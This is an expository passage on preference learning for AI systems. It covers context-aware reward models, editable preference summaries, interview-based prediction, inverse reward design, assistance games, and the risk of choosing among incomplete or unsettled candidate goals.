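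Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts at random and generating pairs of replies that differ in one chosen feature. They also suggest collecting rationales, because real users' goals aren't visible, unlike those in the experiment. Random assignment suits contractors who apply a company's standard, but it is more awkward for users, who have to imagine needing the answer to someone else's question.

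### Stating the context first

A rater who prefers D to C might be thinking of a pharmacist who wants a quick reminder and will spot the error, while another rater imagines a worried patient. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose settling such assumptions before anyone compares the answers. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true gap between two answers in context $c$, $\hat\Delta_c$ the reward model's estimate, and $\hat c$ the context the model assumes. Then

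$$\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|\;\le\;\big|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c\big|+\big|\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}\big|.$$

The first term on the right is the model's error when it knows the context, and the second is how much that error changes when the model assumes the wrong context. If a model judges well in a known context, most of the remaining work is to find out the context, which a person may be able to state in one sentence.

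To test whether models use the context, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about nutrition is better for a nutrition class, and one about sales is better for a business competition. Without the context, no model could do better than chance. Given a scenario like these as context, GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 75% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on such examples did so 96% of the time. On a similar dataset from another group, the trained model scored 79%, up from 68% before this training.

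The context had little effect on some reward models' ratings. When the researchers asked for high ratings for bad answers, one model's ratings still matched people's ordinary preferences 72% of the time. So writing a context into the prompt doesn't guarantee that the labels will reflect it.

One context can also apply to many comparisons. The researchers invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo label the test examples as each user would. Without a profile, their reward model matched these labels 53% of the time. With a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from two of the user's choices, it matched 64% of the time. With a profile inferred from 32 choices, it matched 76% of the time, close to the 80% it reached with the true profile. But a language model wrote the profiles, the examples and the labels, and real people may be less consistent.

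### Showing people what the system has inferred

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that lets people correct a preference model directly. A language model looks at many pairs of options, suggests reasons for choosing each option, and condenses those reasons into 10 or 15 named qualities, such as emotional depth in films. The method then finds the direction in the preference model's representation that corresponds to each quality. After a person makes a choice, the method can show them statements about what they seem to like and let them remove or adjust each one.

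The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. Compared with using the same number of random directions, fitting preferences only along the named qualities improved predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. The next table shows what people's corrections added.

| Type of correction | Dilemmas | Films |
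|---|---|---|
| Confirm or remove each statement | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adjust the strength of each preference | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices, which is what we would expect if corrections supply information that the choices leave out. The named qualities may matter less for prediction. For films, the named qualities did about as well as directions that a standard statistical method found without using words, so their main advantage there is that people can read and edit them.

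People preferred the corrected summaries of their tastes in every case, including the one where the corrections did not improve accuracy. A developer therefore can't treat a user's approval of a summary as proof that it is right, especially since people will also defend choices they never made. Testing the corrected model on new choices is a better check.

### Interviewing people about their goals

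In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), language models interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, basing follow-up questions on their answers. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices. It was 40.0% accurate with the whole transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time.

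To explain the mistakes, the researchers had another language model examine them. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. People had described their values and fears in general terms, and only 9 of 782 combinations of person and question included an explicit statement about that kind of situation. Someone can say they value both honesty and kindness without revealing which they would give up when the two conflict.

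The sample was small, but large enough to make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that force the same trade-offs as the decisions to be predicted. Their own fixed follow-up questions partly did this, for instance by asking about a forced compromise, but didn't help, so the scenarios may have to be very close to the real decisions. Interviews may work better for matters of taste. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) reports success with a system that asks people which kinds of image they like and how images make them feel. Those questions are much closer to what the system has to predict.

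### Acting while several goals remain

A system often has to act before anyone has settled its goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that must cross dirt and grass, and forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into the lava. Theirs treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. If $w^*$ is the designer's true goal, $\tilde w$ the written reward and $\tilde M$ the environment the designer had in mind, they assume

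$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\,\big|\,\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big).$$

Here $\xi$ is a route the robot might take under the written reward, $\phi(\xi)$ its features, and $\beta$ the designer's skill. In words, designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the places they have thought about. Those places contained no lava, so a goal that penalises lava explains the written reward just as well as one that doesn't, and the robot stays uncertain between the two.

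The robot loses that uncertainty if it maximises its average score over the possible goals, because this is the same as having one goal with averaged weights. Suppose a shortcut over unknown ground is 3 points better than the safe route under one goal and 2 points worse under another, equally likely goal. The shortcut is better by half a point on average, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot choose the route with the best worst case, which in this example is the safe one. In simple grid worlds, it reliably avoided lava. It did less well when it saw the ground only through a classifier with no category for lava.

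Caution has two weaknesses. The robot avoids good things the designer didn't foresee, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Choosing by the worst case, like favouring the worst-off rater, also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each scale. The researchers had to choose a reference point, and their choice affected the results.

Sometimes a system can avoid the conflict. A chatbot that is unsure whether a user wants accuracy, brevity or caution can write a reply like A, which is good by all three standards. If it can offer only C or D, it can ask what the user wants. Suppose one of these replies is worth 1 point more to a user who wants accuracy, the other is worth 1 point more to a user who wants brevity, and a user who wants only caution is indifferent. If the three goals are equally likely, guessing gains the point a third of the time and asking first gains it two thirds of the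 time. Asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to the user is less than a third of a point. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up from 2018, adds questions to the method for written rewards.

Assistance games, which researchers introduced in 2014 and 2016, build this reasoning into training. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues describe them as games in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. Standard RLHF rewards a chatbot for a single reply that raters like, which discourages clarifying questions. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the person's real goal, so the assistant benefits from finding out what that goal is, but not from merely looking helpful.

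Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny games of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible designs. A simulated person working alone completed 71% of the house and needed 200 building actions. With the assistant's help, the pair completed 80%, and the person needed only 158. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and after a person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

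An assistant can learn from people's actions only if it has a good model of how they behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant should infer from an action depends on the person's entire strategy, including what they would have done with a different goal. For example, a user's silence after a long answer is evidence that they don't want short answers if users who want them always complain about long ones, but it isn't evidence if those users never complain.

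### Goals that nobody has listed or settled

All of these methods choose among candidate goals, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that theirs can't be expected to work if neither the true goal nor something close to it is among them. The developer may not notice that the true goal is missing. Suppose the principal wants accuracy on medical questions and brevity on trivial ones, but the developer considers only the three simple goals. If half of the C and D pairs are medical, C will win about half of the comparisons. After 40 comparisons split evenly, Bayes' rule gives a 98% probability to caution, since it is the only candidate that predicts an even split. More questions of the same kind would make the developer still more confident. Sorting the verdicts by topic would reveal the mistake, because C would win most of the medical comparisons and lose most of the others.

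A principal may also have no settled goal. Su and colleagues suggest that people seldom state how they would resolve a particular trade-off, and that when they do, they are often justifying a choice they have already made. A company may have said that its chatbot should be accurate and brief without ever considering how much accuracy it would give up to spare a patient three paragraphs of reading. An employee shown C and D will still pick one, and the Bayesian update will count that choice as evidence of a goal the company already had. In that case, the developer should put the question to people entitled to decide it, let them discuss it, and record their answer as a new decision that they may later revise.
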